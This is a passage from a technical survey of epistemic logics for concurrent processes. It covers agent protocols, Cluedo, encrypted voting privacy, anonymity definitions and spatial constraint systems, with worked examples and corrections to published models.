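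The rule can also give too much knowledge to the agent who makes the assignment. Suppose Ann knows that exactly one of two lamps, p and q, is on, but not which. She switches p on without looking. She should now know that p is on and still be unsure about q. If p was already on, the actual world is still {p}, and the rule deletes its link to {q}, so she counts as knowing that q is off. If q was on, the actual world becomes {p,q}, and the rule deletes its link to ∅, the only world she could have confused with it, so she counts as knowing that q is on. Deleting these links would be right if Ann had read the value of p, but she overwrote it without reading it.

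These problems do not arise in Aldini and Fusco's three examples. There, the agents who make assignments know every fact from the start, and what the other agents know about the remaining facts does not depend on the fact that changes.

### The FIPA query protocol, state by state

Two of the examples come from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities that set standards for communication between programs. The query protocol in FIPA (2002) lets one program, the Initiator, ask another, the Participant, whether a statement is true. The Participant refuses or agrees. If it agrees, it then reports a failure or sends the answer in a message called inform-t/f.

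In Aldini and Fusco's model, a web application queries a database server that knows all the facts. The server records its decision in the fact acc, "the query is accepted", and sends the value of acc to the client in a message called notify. The standard makes the message of agreement optional, lets the Initiator cancel, and lets either side reply that it has not understood, but the model omits these possibilities.

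Let the database contain a single fact p, which is true. At the start, acc is false and the client cannot tell any of the four worlds apart. If the server accepts and answers the query, the run is as follows:

| Step | Label | Actual world afterwards | Groups of worlds the client cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | {p} | all four together |
| Client sends query-if | τ | {p} | all four together |
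| Server sets acc to 1 | τ | {p,acc} | all four together |
| Server sends acc (notify) | τ | {p,acc} | {p,acc} and {acc}; {p} and ∅ |
| Client performs is_agree | is_agree | {p,acc} | {p,acc} and {acc}; {p} and ∅ |
| Server sends p (inform-t/f) | τ | {p,acc} | none |
| Client performs ok | ok | {p,acc} | none |

The query carries the formula ⊤, which is true in every world, so sending it deletes no links. The assignment adds no links, because the client's relation already contains them all. After the notification, the client's options are [acc]is_agree and [¬acc]is_refuse, and only the first is possible because the client knows acc. The server's process offers to send either p or ¬p, but the server can send only what it knows, so it has to answer honestly.

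Aldini and Fusco check this formula at the start:

⟨τ⟩⟨τ⟩⟨τ⟩⟨is_agree⟩⟨τ⟩⌈K_client p⌉

The formula means that some run with these five labels ends in a state where the client knows p. The run in the table has these labels up to the server's answer. It then reaches a state where the client's relation links {p,acc} only to itself. Since p is true in {p,acc}, the client knows p and the formula holds.

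If [τ] replaces the last ⟨τ⟩, the formula becomes false. A report of failure also has the label τ, and after it the client still does not know p. Since every message has this label, a formula cannot refer to one kind of message directly. The client's own action ok solves the problem here, because the client can perform it only after an answer:

⟨ok⟩⊤ → ⌈K_client p ∨ K_client ¬p⌉

This formula is true in every state. Aldini and Fusco's version for larger databases requires only that the client know the value of at least one database fact. That condition stays true after the first answer, so their version does not test whether later queries receive the right answers.

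After ok, the client can ask again. The server then sets acc again, so the client no longer knows acc but still knows p. The client can know acc, p, both or neither, and acc has two values, which gives eight combinations of facts and knowledge. The graph is therefore finite even though the protocol never ends. Aldini and Fusco observe that after a refusal or a failure, both processes are back where they started, but the client now knows acc, unlike at the start. If the server reset acc to 0 at the end of each such round, these states would merge with the initial one.

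### Accepting an offer by inference

The second FIPA example is the contract net protocol, in which a client broadcasts a call for offers. Two suppliers, S₁ and S₂, reply with their conditions, p₁ and p₂. The client accepts the offer from Sₙ if it knows that the offer is acceptable (accₙ), and rejects it otherwise. The guards for accepting and rejecting are accₙ and ¬K_client accₙ, exactly one of which is satisfied.

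At the start, the client knows its own requirement r₂ and the implication r₂ ∧ p₂ → acc₂. If S1 replies first, the client learns p₁ but cannot derive acc₁ from it, so it rejects the offer. Then S2 replies and the client learns p₂. Every world the client still considers possible contains r₂ and p₂, and therefore acc₂, so it accepts. Neither message contained acc₂, but the client can infer it because the rule for sending has removed the links to all worlds where acc₂ is false.

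The initial state is inconsistent as printed. Its actual world is {r₂, p₁, p₂}, where acc₂ is false. The implication r₂ ∧ p₂ → acc₂ is therefore false in that world, so the client cannot know it. If acc₂ is added to the actual world, the run proceeds as Aldini and Fusco describe.

They also use the example to show why a timeout is needed. If S2 is accepted but fails to deliver, and the client has already rejected S1, the client waits for an offer that never comes. The processes include a timeout action, but its guard is a formula that no agent knows in this scenario.

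### Cluedo

The largest example is a simplified version of the board game Cluedo, with three players, a dealer and eight cards. The dealer sets two cards aside and gives each player two. On each turn, a player names two cards. The other players, one after the other, must each privately show her one of those cards or say that they have neither. A player wins by working out which two cards the dealer set aside.

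The model has 24 facts of the form "player x has card i" and eight of the form "card i is secret", written q_i. When a player shows a card, the third player sees this happen but doesn't see which card it is. In the model, the player who answers therefore sends the third player the disjunction "I have the first card or I have the second." If the third player later learns that it is not the first, then under the rules she knows that it is the second.

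Player x wins if β_x is true, where β_x is the disjunction of K_x(q_i ∧ q_k) over all pairs of cards. At the end of her turn, she tells the dealer either β_x or ¬β_x. She can send only what she knows, and by introspection she always knows exactly one of the two, so the rule for sending also determines whether the game ends.

For comparison, Aldini and Fusco modelled the game in NuSMV, a model checker in which the designer describes a system by its variables and how they can change.

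| | Process language | NuSMV |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the description | fewer than 20 lines | about 200 lines and 58 variables |
| Deals covered | all 2,520 | one, fixed in advance |
| Inference from exchanges between the other two players | computed by the rules | left out |

There are 28 × 15 × 6 possible deals, where the factors count the choices for the secret pair, the first player's cards and the second player's cards. For full inference in NuSMV, the designer would have to write out every deduction, which Aldini and Fusco expect to be much more complicated and error-prone.

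The comparison measures how much a designer has to write rather than how long checking takes. The NuSMV model has about 2²⁰ (one million) states. In the process language, 32 facts give each state 2³² (more than four billion) worlds. Most of these worlds are impossible deals, such as one where all three players hold the same card.

These impossible worlds also mean that no player can win under Aldini and Fusco's definitions, although their main result is that some player eventually can. The players' initial relations place no restriction on the secret cards, and no message to a player mentions any q_i. A player who knew all six cards in the players' hands would still not know that the other two were secret. To correct this, the dealer can broadcast a formula stating that each card is in exactly one place and that everyone has two. The players then consider at most 2,520 worlds possible.

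The printed process for the players needs a correction too. It begins by waiting for a deal and returns to that point after every turn or answer, but the dealer deals only once. The game therefore stops during the first turn. It should return to the point just after the deal instead.

The reported results hold with both corrections. Suppose player 0 has cards 1 and 2, player 1 has 3 and 4, player 2 has 5 and 6, and the secret cards are 7 and 8. If player 0 happens to ask about 7 and 8, both opponents say they have neither, and she knows the secret after one turn.

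Aldini and Fusco's other result is that "no player knows the secret" holds "globally", which in their logic means only that it holds throughout one endless path. The players follow such a path if they all keep asking about their own two cards. Each player then learns only that the cards an opponent names are either in that opponent's hand or secret. Player 0, for example, can never rule out that player 1 has 7 and 8 and that 3 and 4 are secret. The result shows that the game may go on forever, but not that the players can never learn the secret.

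### One private message in three frameworks

Aldini and Fusco call communication in their language private because only the receivers learn the formula. The same event gives different results in PAi, an action model and a KLTS. Suppose Ann has seen that a coin shows heads, and Bob and Carol know that only she has looked. Ann tells Bob the result while Carol is absent. What does Carol then know about Bob?

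In PAi, which Dechesne and colleagues designed, one can write the event as

(Ann)h ; (Ann,Bob)tell_h + (Ann)t ; (Ann,Bob)tell_t

where h and t are the two results of the toss and both have the public appearance "toss". Carol does not notice the message, so tell_h and tell_t have the public appearance τ. Once the coin has landed, four histories are possible: h, t, h followed by tell_h, and t followed by tell_t. Carol has seen only "toss" in each, so she cannot tell them apart. Bob knows the result in the last two but not in the first two. Carol is therefore unsure whether Bob knows, and the message changes nothing for her, because she could not rule it out beforehand either.

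In the action model for a private message, Carol is the bystander who suspects nothing, as Bob was in the earlier example. After the product update, she considers only (h,n) and (t,n) possible, where n is the event in which nothing happens. Bob cannot tell these two apart, so Carol wrongly believes that he does not know how the coin fell. Bystanders in the e-calculus make the same mistake. *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (2015), which describes a language for specifying how actions affect agents' beliefs, likewise requires "oblivious" agents to keep the beliefs they had before an announcement.

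In a KLTS whose only fact is p, "the coin shows heads", Bob and Carol at first cannot tell the worlds {p} and ∅ apart, and Carol knows that Bob does not know whether p is true. The rule for sending deletes Bob's link between the two worlds, so he then knows in both whether p is true. Carol still cannot tell the worlds apart, but she now knows that Bob knows whether p is true.

| Framework | What Carol considers possible after the message | Her view of Bob |
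|---|---|---|
| PAi, message invisible to her | heads or tails, with or without a message | unsure whether he knows the result |
| Action model, private message | heads or tails, without a message | believes, wrongly, that he does not know |
| KLTS | heads or tails, with Bob informed | knows that he knows |

The KLTS answer would be correct if Carol had watched Ann tell Bob the result but had not heard it. PAi gives the same answer if tell_h and tell_t both look like "whisper" to her, since she then knows that one of the two messages was sent.

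This holds for every use of the rule for sending. The rule changes the relations in the same way as an action model with two events, with preconditions ψ and ¬ψ, which only the receivers can tell apart. Every world satisfies exactly one precondition, so the product update keeps one copy of each world and removes only the receivers' links between ψ-worlds and ¬ψ-worlds. In such an action model, everybody knows that the receivers have learned whether ψ is true.

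The difference affects verification results. Suppose a protocol must ensure that Carol knows Bob has received a key, but the designer forgot to include an acknowledgement. In a KLTS, the protocol can still pass the check, because Carol knows what Bob has learned as soon as he learns it. Conversely, a check that Carol does not find out about a secret exchange fails even if she cannot observe the exchange.

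The language can produce the PAi result if the modeller adds a fact m, "Ann has told Bob". At the start m is false, and Bob and Carol both know this. Ann performs set(m, 1) and then sends Bob p ∧ m. After the assignment, neither Bob nor Carol can tell any of the four worlds apart. The message then lets Bob, but not Carol, distinguish {p,m} from the other three. Carol considers both {p,m}, where Bob knows p, and {p}, where he does not, possible, so she is unsure whether he knows p. The modeller needs another such fact for each message whose occurrence should stay hidden. The language cannot produce the false belief of the private action model, because every relation in these models must be an equivalence relation, so no agent can rule out the actual world.

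## Knowledge when messages are encrypted

PAi's fixed audiences do not work for encrypted messages, because Bob may store a message and receive its key only later. If the modeller includes Bob in the message's audience, he can read it before he has the key, and if not, he can't read it even after the key arrives.

### Holding a message and knowing a fact

Encryption also gives the phrase "Bob knows the vote" two meanings. It can mean that Bob can derive a particular message from those he holds, for example by decrypting one of them. It can also mean that a statement about the vote is true in every run that Bob cannot rule out, which is the meaning of K in the earlier sections. Chadha, Delaune and Kremer, in *Epistemic Logic for the Applied Pi Calculus* (2009), use "knowledge" only for K and speak of the messages in an intruder's "possession".

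Being able to derive a piece of data does not imply knowing facts about it, or vice versa. In an election between candidates 0 and 1, Bob can derive both names, since they are on the ballot paper, but he may not know which one Ann chose. Conversely, if Bob sees the same encrypted message twice, he knows that both copies have the same content, even if he cannot derive that content.

### The applied pi-calculus

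Martín Abadi and Cédric Fournet introduced the applied pi-calculus in 2001. It extends the pi-calculus, in which processes send only names, by letting them send terms built with functions such as enc and dec. The modeller supplies equations for the functions, such as dec(enc(x,k),k) = x, which means that decrypting with the right key recovers the message. An attacker can apply the functions but cannot exploit any properties beyond those the equations give.

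The process νk.P creates a new name k, such as a key or a random number, and then behaves as P. Nothing outside P has k unless P sends it. When a process sends a term M to its environment, the calculus records {M/x}, where x is a label an observer can use to refer to M. The transition shows x but not M. Deleting all the running processes from a state leaves the frame, which consists of the new names and these records, which list everything the observer has received.

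A term is derivable from a frame if the observer has a recipe for it, meaning a term that equals it and contains only labels, public names and functions. From the frame

νk,s.{enc(s,k)/x₁, k/x₂}

the observer can derive s by the recipe dec(x₁,x₂). Without x₂, s has no recipe.

Two frames are statically equivalent if they have the same labels and every test, which compares two recipes, either succeeds in both frames or fails in both. Static equivalence thus serves as an indistinguishability relation for an observer with a fixed set of messages.

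### An encrypted vote

Suppose Ann encrypts her vote v with the election authority's public key pk(k). The authority alone has the private key k, and the equation adec(aenc(v,pk(k)),k) = v describes decryption. The observer has the public key and the encrypted vote:

νk.{pk(k)/x₁, aenc(v,pk(k))/x₂}

The observer cannot decrypt x₂, but can encrypt 0 with the public key x₁ and compare the result with x₂. The test aenc(0,x₁) = x₂ succeeds if Ann voted for 0 and fails if she voted for 1, so the two frames are not statically equivalent and the observer knows the vote.

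The remedy is to include a new random number r in each encryption, so that Ann sends aenc(v,r,pk(k)). An observer who encrypts 0 now has to choose another random number, which gives a different result whether or not Ann voted for 0. Without more information, the observer has no test that can tell the two votes apart.

| What the observer has | A test that reveals the vote |
|---|---|
| Public key x₁ and vote x₂, encrypted without a random number | aenc(0,x₁) = x₂ |
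| Public key x₁ and vote x₂, encrypted with a secret r | none |
| The same, and r as x₃ | aenc(0,x₃,x₁) = x₂ |
| The same, but the private key k as x₃ instead of r | adec(x₂,x₃) = 0 |

The third row applies if Ann sells her vote and hands over r as proof.

Ordinary Kripke semantics has difficulty with the second row. The term aenc(0,r,pk(k)) contains 0 in every possible world, so every agent that refers to this term knows its contents. Cohen and Dam, in *A Complete Axiomatization of Knowledge and Cryptography* (2007), therefore permute the messages between worlds to reflect what agents cannot compute. They report that this ties their logic closely to static equivalence.

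### Knowledge over the runs of a protocol

A frame describes one moment, but an intruder can also learn from the order of events. Chadha and colleagues therefore extend static equivalence to traces. Ignoring internal steps, two traces look the same to the intruder if they contain the same visible inputs and outputs in the same order, and the frames after each of these steps are statically equivalent. K φ is true at a point in a run if φ is true at every point, in any run of the process, where the trace so far looks the same to the intruder.

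The intruder has perfect recall, and receiving a key can let it distinguish traces that looked the same before. The logic has a knowledge operator K only for the intruder, because a process in the applied pi-calculus records only what its environment has received. Chadha and colleagues also leave out replication, the operator for unlimited copies of a process, so that every run is finite.

The logic has a predicate Has(M), which means that the intruder can derive the message M. A process can also contain events that the intruder does not see, which the modeller adds so that formulas can refer to secrets and to the stages of a protocol. In the table, □ means "now and at every later point of the run".

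| Property | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | □∀z(secret(z) → ¬Has(z)) | The intruder never derives a value marked as secret |
| Authentication | □∀z(end(z) → begin(z)) | A finishes a session only if B took part in it |
| Fair contract signing | □∀c(Aend(c) → (¬Bcontract(c) ∨ Acontract(c))) | When A has finished, B has A's signature only if A has B's |
| Privacy of Ann's vote | □(K Avote(v) → Bvote(v)), for v = 0 and v = 1 | The intruder learns Ann's vote only if Bob voted the same way |

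Only privacy needs K. Its formula makes an exception for unanimous votes because the published result then reveals how everybody voted.

An older definition of privacy uses no knowledge operator. Let V(a,b) be the protocol in which Ann votes for a and Bob for b. The definition requires V(0,1) and V(1,0) to be bisimilar, so that swapping the votes makes no difference. Chadha and colleagues compare this with the formula by way of trace equivalence, which requires only that every trace of either process have a counterpart in the other that looks the same. They prove two theorems:

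- If V(0,1) and V(1,0) are trace equivalent, the privacy formula holds for both voters.
- If the privacy formula holds for both voters and the protocol is "equivalent for aborts", V(0,1) and V(1,0) are trace equivalent.

The condition in the second theorem is that, for every complete run that does not reveal which votes were cast, the protocol can produce a run that looks the same whatever Ann and Bob chose. To see why this is necessary, suppose the protocol either publishes the totals or stops with an error message, and the error can occur for every combination of votes except 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob. An intruder who sees the error can exclude that combination but does not know either person's vote, so the formula holds. But V(0,1) can produce the error and V(1,0) cannot, so they are not trace equivalent.

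Bisimilarity is stricter than privacy requires. The processes c.(d.0 + e.0) and c.d.0 + c.e.0 from the first section produce the same traces but are not bisimilar. If swapping the votes turned one into the other, an observer of the traces would learn nothing. Chadha and colleagues still recommend bisimilarity for proving privacy, because it implies trace equivalence and has better proof techniques.

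Has differs from K in this respect. Suppose one intruder has received a new random number n, and another has received only its hash, which nobody can invert. Their frames are statically equivalent because each contains one unfamiliar value. But the formula "the intruder has the hash of something it cannot derive" is true only of the second intruder, so equivalent processes can satisfy different secrecy formulas.

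### Looking back with a new key

CryptoPAi, Mahrooghi and Mousavi's extension of PAi to encrypted messages, has a knowledge operator for every agent. As Mahrooghi and Jalili define it, one compares two histories from agent i's point of view in three steps:

1. Collect all the messages that i has seen in each history, and derive every key that i can obtain from them.
2. Replace each encrypted part that i cannot open by a box □_r, where r identifies the act of encryption that produced it.
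3. Check whether the two sequences match after a consistent renaming of keys, of random numbers and of the labels r.

The second step uses all the keys that i has now, even on messages that arrived before the keys did. Suppose Bob sees an encrypted digit on channel a and later receives its key k on channel b. In the table, {0}_k is the digit 0 encrypted under k.

| What Bob has received | His view if the digit is 0 | His view if the digit is 1 |
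|---|---|---|
| The encrypted digit | a(□_r) | a(□_r) |
| The encrypted digit, then k | a({0}_k), b(k) | a({1}_k), b(k) |

The views match in the first row but not in the second, as they should.

The labels on the boxes model randomised encryption. If Bob sees two copies of one encrypted message, both boxes have the same label. If somebody encrypts the same text twice, the labels differ, just as they would for two different texts. In this version, which has only symmetric keys, no agent can recognise a message by encrypting a guess. CryptoPAi would therefore not detect the fault in the vote without a random number. To detect it, a modeller must be able to choose the equations, as in the applied pi-calculus. However, CryptoPAi can express what one participant knows about another's knowledge, which a logic with a single K for the intruder cannot.

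### Which part of a system can derive a message

Other agents' access to messages can matter as well as the attacker's. In *A Spatial-Epistemic Logic for Reasoning about Security Protocols*, Toninho and Caires (2011) give the example of two agents, P and Q, who obtain keys from a server S. P and Q trust S to send the right keys, but S should not learn the value v they exchange.

In this logic, K v means that a process can derive v, and the formula A | B holds if the process splits into two parts, one satisfying A and the other B. The requirement has two halves:

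- eventually (K v | K v | ¬K v)
- always (2 | ¬K v)

The number 2 stands for a part with exactly two processes. Together, the formulas require that two parts eventually have v while the rest does not, and that at every stage there are two processes such that the rest cannot derive v. The formulas do not name P and Q, but a modeller can tag an agent and refer to it directly.

A process "knows" only what it can derive from the terms in the code it has yet to run. An agent that receives v and stops becomes the process 0, which knows nothing. Agents therefore have perfect recall only if the modeller builds it in. In the example, P and Q finish by offering v on a channel that nobody reads, so v stays in their code.

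The procedure for checking K v starts from the set of terms in the code. It applies functions such as dec wherever an equation allows, adds the results to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. For example, given enc(v,k), enc(k,j) and j, it obtains k in the first round and v in the second. After the last round, it checks whether functions such as enc or pairing can build v from the set. The procedure stops because the right-hand side of each equation must be a proper part of the left-hand side, so every result is smaller than the terms that produced it. Exclusive or, whose arguments can be swapped, requires a different treatment.

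Toninho and Caires prove that model checking for the whole logic is decidable for bounded processes, which can reach only finitely many essentially different states. To include an attacker, they add an action that sends any message the attacker can construct. They can generate an attacker from any finite protocol that intercepts every output and uses this action to answer every input. This attacker can build infinitely many messages, so their extension of the model checker SLMC limits the size of each message. The extended checker correctly accepted a small authentication protocol and rejected a version that leaked the key. If it finds no attack, one that uses larger messages might still exist. The limit is not needed for attackers who only listen.

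The logic cannot express the privacy of a vote because its K applies to messages, not statements. K 0 and K 1 are true for every agent that has a ballot paper.

### Anonymity as a formula and as an equivalence

Tsukada, Mano and colleagues use "privacy" to mean hiding what an agent did and "anonymity" to mean hiding who performed an action. In *CSP and Anonymity* (1996), Schneider and Sidiropoulos define anonymity without a knowledge operator. They use Tony Hoare's process calculus CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes) and describe a process by its set of traces.

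Suppose an observer should be unable to tell apart the events in a set A, such as "donor 0 gives" and "donor 1 gives". A process P is strongly anonymous if its set of traces stays the same when every event in A is renamed to a new event α and every α is then allowed to be any event in A. In one example, donor 0 always gives £5, donor 1 always gives £10, and a charity then announces its thanks. This process is not anonymous, because the renaming produces a trace in which donor 0 gives £10, which was impossible before. If the observer cannot see the amounts, they are hidden before the test, and the process passes. The model checker FDR can compare the two sets of traces automatically.

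Halpern and O'Neill, in *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* (2005), use interpreted systems, where an agent knows whatever is true at all points at which its local state is the same. Let θ(i,a) mean that agent i performs action a at some time in the run, and let P_j φ abbreviate ¬K_j ¬φ, "j considers φ possible". They define three levels of anonymity:

- Minimal anonymity: j never knows θ(i,a).
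- Anonymity up to a group: if i performs a, then j considers θ(i′,a) possible for every member i′ of the group.
- Total anonymity: the same, where the group contains everybody except j.

Total anonymity implies minimal anonymity if there are at least three agents and no two of them perform a in the same run. Without the second condition, j might know that everybody performed a, which is consistent with total anonymity but not with minimal anonymity.

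Strong anonymity implies anonymity up to the group of donors. Suppose the observer sees every event but cannot tell the events in A apart. By the definition of strong anonymity, replacing "donor 0 gives" with "donor 1 gives" in any run produces another run, which looks the same to the observer.

The converse is false. Suppose one of the two donors gives twice and the other gives nothing. The observer sees two donations and cannot tell who made them, so the knowledge formula holds. But the renaming also allows each donor to give once, which the process does not, so strong anonymity fails. The trace definition also requires hiding whether the two donations came from the same person.

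In *Trace Equivalence and Epistemic Logic to Express Security Properties*, Minami (2020) looks for the equivalence that best matches the intuitive meaning of security properties. The attacker can send messages and observe inputs and outputs, but cannot control the participants or see which other actions they could have taken. Minami defines a logic for this attacker with K, tests of equality between terms, and operators for the past and future. Two processes are trace equivalent exactly when every trace of either has a counterpart in the other that satisfies the same formulas at each step. Unlike the logic of Chadha and colleagues, Minami's has no Has predicate, so the hash example does not arise.

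Minami calls a value x totally secret if the attacker never learns any property of x, except properties that hold whatever the value of x. If changing x always gives a trace equivalent process, then x is totally secret. Minami's theorem also states the converse, but this needs the further condition that x is the only value unknown to the attacker.

To see why, let x be Ann's vote, and suppose the voting machine has a switch whose position the attacker doesn't know. The machine publishes the vote if the switch is on, and an arbitrary 0 or 1 if it is off. An attacker who sees 0 cannot exclude a vote for 1, because the switch may be off. The vote is therefore totally secret. But when the switch is on, different votes produce different outputs, so the processes are not trace equivalent. Minami's proof overlooks such cases because changing x can make the property it uses false for only one setting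 of the other values.

The same difference affects role interchangeability, which requires that whenever two agents have certain properties, the attacker considers it possible that they have each other's. If swapping one agent's value with any other agent's always gives a trace equivalent process, that agent's role is interchangeable for all properties. Minami proves the converse for processes with two unknown values and gives a counterexample with three. An equivalence between processes keeps the third value fixed during the swap, but the attacker does not know that value and may consider the swap possible only if the third value changes too.

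Trace equivalence has an advantage over formulas about knowledge when a protocol becomes part of a larger system. Minami proves that equivalent processes remain equivalent in any surroundings, but a formula about knowledge that holds for a process on its own may fail there. Suppose one process reveals whether x = a and another reveals whether x = b. If x is neither, an attacker who observes only one of them still considers the other value possible. An attacker who observes both running side by side learns that x is neither. Total secrecy can also be lost if there are other unknown values, contrary to a theorem of Minami's. In the voting machine example, a system that lets the attacker turn on the switch exposes the vote.

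No algorithm can decide in general whether a process satisfies one of Minami's formulas, even when equality between terms is decidable. Minami identifies a decidable case in which the equations have the form that Toninho and Caires require, processes have no replication, unknown values are simple names, and the attacker can only forward messages unchanged.

The result of an equivalence check also depends on how the model treats the network. In some models every message goes to the attacker, while in others two participants can also communicate directly. In *On the semantics of communications when verifying equivalence properties*, Babel, Cheval and Kremer (2020) prove that neither model is stricter than the other for indistinguishability. A third model, in which participants can communicate directly but the attacker always overhears them, gives strictly stronger equivalences. They also implement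 trace equivalence for all three models in the tool DEEPSEC and identify two classes of protocols for which the models agree.

None of these definitions considers probability. Halpern and O'Neill describe a case with 102 agents in which an observer assigns a 99% probability to one agent having performed an action and 0.01% to each of the others. The action is totally anonymous by these definitions, although the observer is nearly certain who performed it. Halpern and O'Neill therefore add versions of the definitions that limit the probability the observer assigns to each suspect or require it to be the same for all suspects.

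Static equivalence also assumes that an attacker can do only what the equations allow. *Advancing Security Protocol Verification* (Dax, 2025) examines the limits of this symbolic model, in which terms represent bit strings. In the computational model, messages are actual bit strings and attackers are algorithms with limited running time. The proof assistant Squirrel verifies protocols in the computational model. It builds on a method for proving equivalence properties that Gergei Bana and Hubert Comon published in 2014, according to *Proof-Theoretical Investigations around Squirrel and CCSA logics* (Baelde, 2024).

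## Knowledge as information held in an agent's own space

Programs in concurrent constraint programming (ccp) compute with partial information, such as "the temperature is above 23", instead of exact values. "Bob knows that the coin shows heads" can therefore be information that one program adds and another waits for. According to *Computing with Epistemic and Spatial Modalities*, this use of knowledge operators as programming constructs is largely unexplored.

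### A store that only grows

The processes of a ccp program share a store of constraints, which holds all the information they have established so far. The process tell(c) adds the constraint c to the store. The process ask(c) → P waits until the store entails c and then behaves as P. If one process tells x > 42, another that asks for x > 10 can proceed. Romero and Rocha (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Spatial Concurrent Constraint Systems with Extrusion*, stress that no process can remove a constraint.

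The constraints form a lattice, where c ⊑ d means that d entails c, and c ⊔ d combines the information in c and d. The bottom element, true, carries no information. The top element, false, is a contradiction and entails everything.

### A space for each agent

*Spatial and Epistemic Modalities in Constraint-Based Process Calculi* (Knight, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2012) divides the store into spaces. Each agent i has a space function s_i, and the constraint s_i(c) means c holds in i's space. Spaces can be nested, so s_Ann(s_Bob(c)) means c holds in the space Ann attributes to Bob. The process [P]_i runs P inside i's space. As in PAi, agents are distinct from processes, and one agent's space can contain many processes.

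| Condition | Meaning | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| S.1: s_i(true) = true | An empty space adds nothing to the store | belief and knowledge |
| S.2: s_i(c ⊔ d) = s_i(c) ⊔ s_i(d) | Holding c and d together is the same as holding each | belief and knowledge |
| E.1: c ⊑ s_i(c) | What i knows is true | knowledge only |
| E.2: s_i(s_i(c)) = s_i(c) | What i knows, i knows that it knows | knowledge only |

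On their own, S.1 and S.2 describe local information or belief. Ann's space can contain "heads" and Bob's "tails" without making the store inconsistent. An agent can also misread information. *Semantic Structures for Spatially-Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* (Valencia, 2019) gives an example in which one agent's space function turns p into ¬p and ¬p into p.

E.1 rules out such disagreements, because s_Ann(heads) ⊔ s_Bob(tails) would entail both "heads" and "tails". It also means that telling "heads" in Bob's space in ccp adds "heads" to the store as a fact, and if the store already contains "tails", the store becomes false. Kripke models have no such effect, because in them Bob can know "heads" only if the coin already shows heads.

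None of these four conditions corresponds to the S5 principle of negative introspection, so Guzmán and Valencia (2016), in *On the Expressiveness of Spatial Constraint Systems*, associate them with S4, which keeps the other S5 principles.

### One process tells, another waits

Suppose one process puts the result of a coin toss in Bob's space, and another process there waits for "heads" before recording that he should pay:

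[tell(heads)]_Bob ‖ [ask(heads) → tell(pay)]_Bob

A process in Bob's space can use only his view of the store, which combines every constraint d for which the store entails s_Bob(d). Any constraint the process adds goes into his space.

| Step | Store afterwards | What Bob's view contains |
|---|---|---|
| Start | true | nothing |
| 1. The first process tells "heads" | s_Bob(heads) | heads |
| 2. The second process finds "heads" and stops waiting | s_Bob(heads) | heads |
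| 3. It tells "pay" | s_Bob(heads) ⊔ s_Bob(pay) | heads, pay |

Moving the second process shows how the calculus for belief differs from the one for knowledge.

| Where the second process runs | Calculus for belief | Calculus for knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| In Bob's space | it proceeds | it proceeds |
| Outside all spaces | it waits | it proceeds, because s_Bob(heads) entails "heads" |
| In Carol's space | it waits | it waits there, but a copy outside proceeds |

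The copy in the last row comes from a rule that Knight and colleagues add for knowledge, which lets any process in an agent's space also run just outside it. If Carol knows that "heads" implies "pay", the implication is true. Bob knows "heads", so "heads" is also true, and therefore "pay" is true. Carol does not know "pay", because "heads" is not in her space.

Neither calculus has a choice operator, and a growing store never invalidates an earlier step. Knight and colleagues therefore find that all fair runs, in which no process that could act waits forever, have the same result, which is the combination of all the stores in the run. To find out whether a terminating program ever gives Bob the information c, one can run it once, in any order, and examine the final store. In PAi, by contrast, every order of parallel actions is a separate history.

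### What the store leaves open

Unlike a Kripke model, a store describes a situation only partly. Knight and colleagues make this precise by treating each constraint as a set of candidates, which are Kripke models with one world marked as actual. The constraint s_i(c) contains the candidates in which every world that agent i considers possible satisfies c. Each tell eliminates candidates from the store.

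In a single Kripke model, either K_Bob heads or its negation is true at the actual world, but a store may entail neither, because Bob may know "heads" in some of the remaining candidate models and not in others. With a store, the programmer does not have to build a complete initial model or decide in advance what each agent does not know.

This makes ignorance hard to express inside a program. A process that is still waiting for s_Bob(heads) cannot conclude that Bob does not know the result, because someone may still tell him. In this lattice, a process could tell the negation of s_Bob(heads), but that constraint would be permanent, so the store would become false as soon as Bob learned the result.

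The muddy children puzzle would run into this problem, because the information conveyed by the children's silence immediately becomes false. A programmer would have to record when such information was true, for example by giving each child a new space for every round. Secrecy is easier to check from outside the program, by testing that the final store does not entail s_Bob(c).

The candidates must also include every situation the agents might reach. Suppose the only states are h and t, and Bob cannot tell them apart. He doesn't know "heads" in either state, so s_Bob(heads) is false, and telling him the result makes the store inconsistent. The modeller has to add two states in which Bob has already been told the result. A product update would calculate the new situation instead.

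Processes can tell and ask only compact constraints, which in this lattice are those that exclude finitely many candidates. If the candidates are all possible Kripke models, even "heads" excludes infinitely many, so no process can tell it. If there are finitely many candidates, every constraint is compact and the restriction disappears.

### What groups can find out

A recursive process can build common knowledge of c among the agents in G, one level of "everyone knows" at a time:

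tell(c) ‖ μX.[tell(c) ‖ X]_G

The process [P]_G runs a copy of P in the space of every member of G. Each level of nested knowledge appears after finitely many steps, but common knowledge is reached only in the limit. Common knowledge is not compact in general, so no process can wait for it.

Knight and colleagues therefore add constraints called announcements. An announcement of c entails the same original constraints as common knowledge of c, but a process can tell the announcement in one step. Their construction supplies no element that combines an announcement with unrelated information, so the result is not a lattice until one adds these combinations.

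Groups can also have distributed knowledge. Suppose Ann's space contains "if heads, Bob wins" and Bob's space contains "heads". Neither space contains "Bob wins", but Guzmán and Valencia's axioms imply that Ann and Bob have it as distributed knowledge. Valencia extends the idea to infinite groups, to cover programs that keep creating agents. One use is to detect contradictions between agents' information before they exchange it. Valencia also discusses conditions under which some finite subgroup must have whatever information an infinite group has.

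### Letting information out

In the calculus for belief, nothing can leave a space. Haar, Perchy and colleagues (2015), in *An Algebraic View of Space/Belief and Extrusion/Utterance for Concurrency/Epistemic Logic*, add an extrusion function ↑_i for each agent i, with the condition

s_i(↑_i c) = c.

Inside i's space, ↑_i c means that c should be posted outside it. By S.2, s_i(c ⊔ ↑_i d) equals s_i(c) ⊔ d, so i keeps c and utters d. The utterance is an opinion if i believes it, and a hoax or intentional lie if it contradicts what i believes. Guzman, Haar and colleagues (2016) developed the theory further in *Belief, Knowledge, Lies and Other Utterances in an Algebra for Space*.

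Suppose Ann believes "heads" but tells Bob "tails", and Bob will announce a bet if he believes "tails":

s_Ann(heads ⊔ ↑_Ann s_Bob(tails)) ⊔ s_Bob(tails → ↑_Bob bet)

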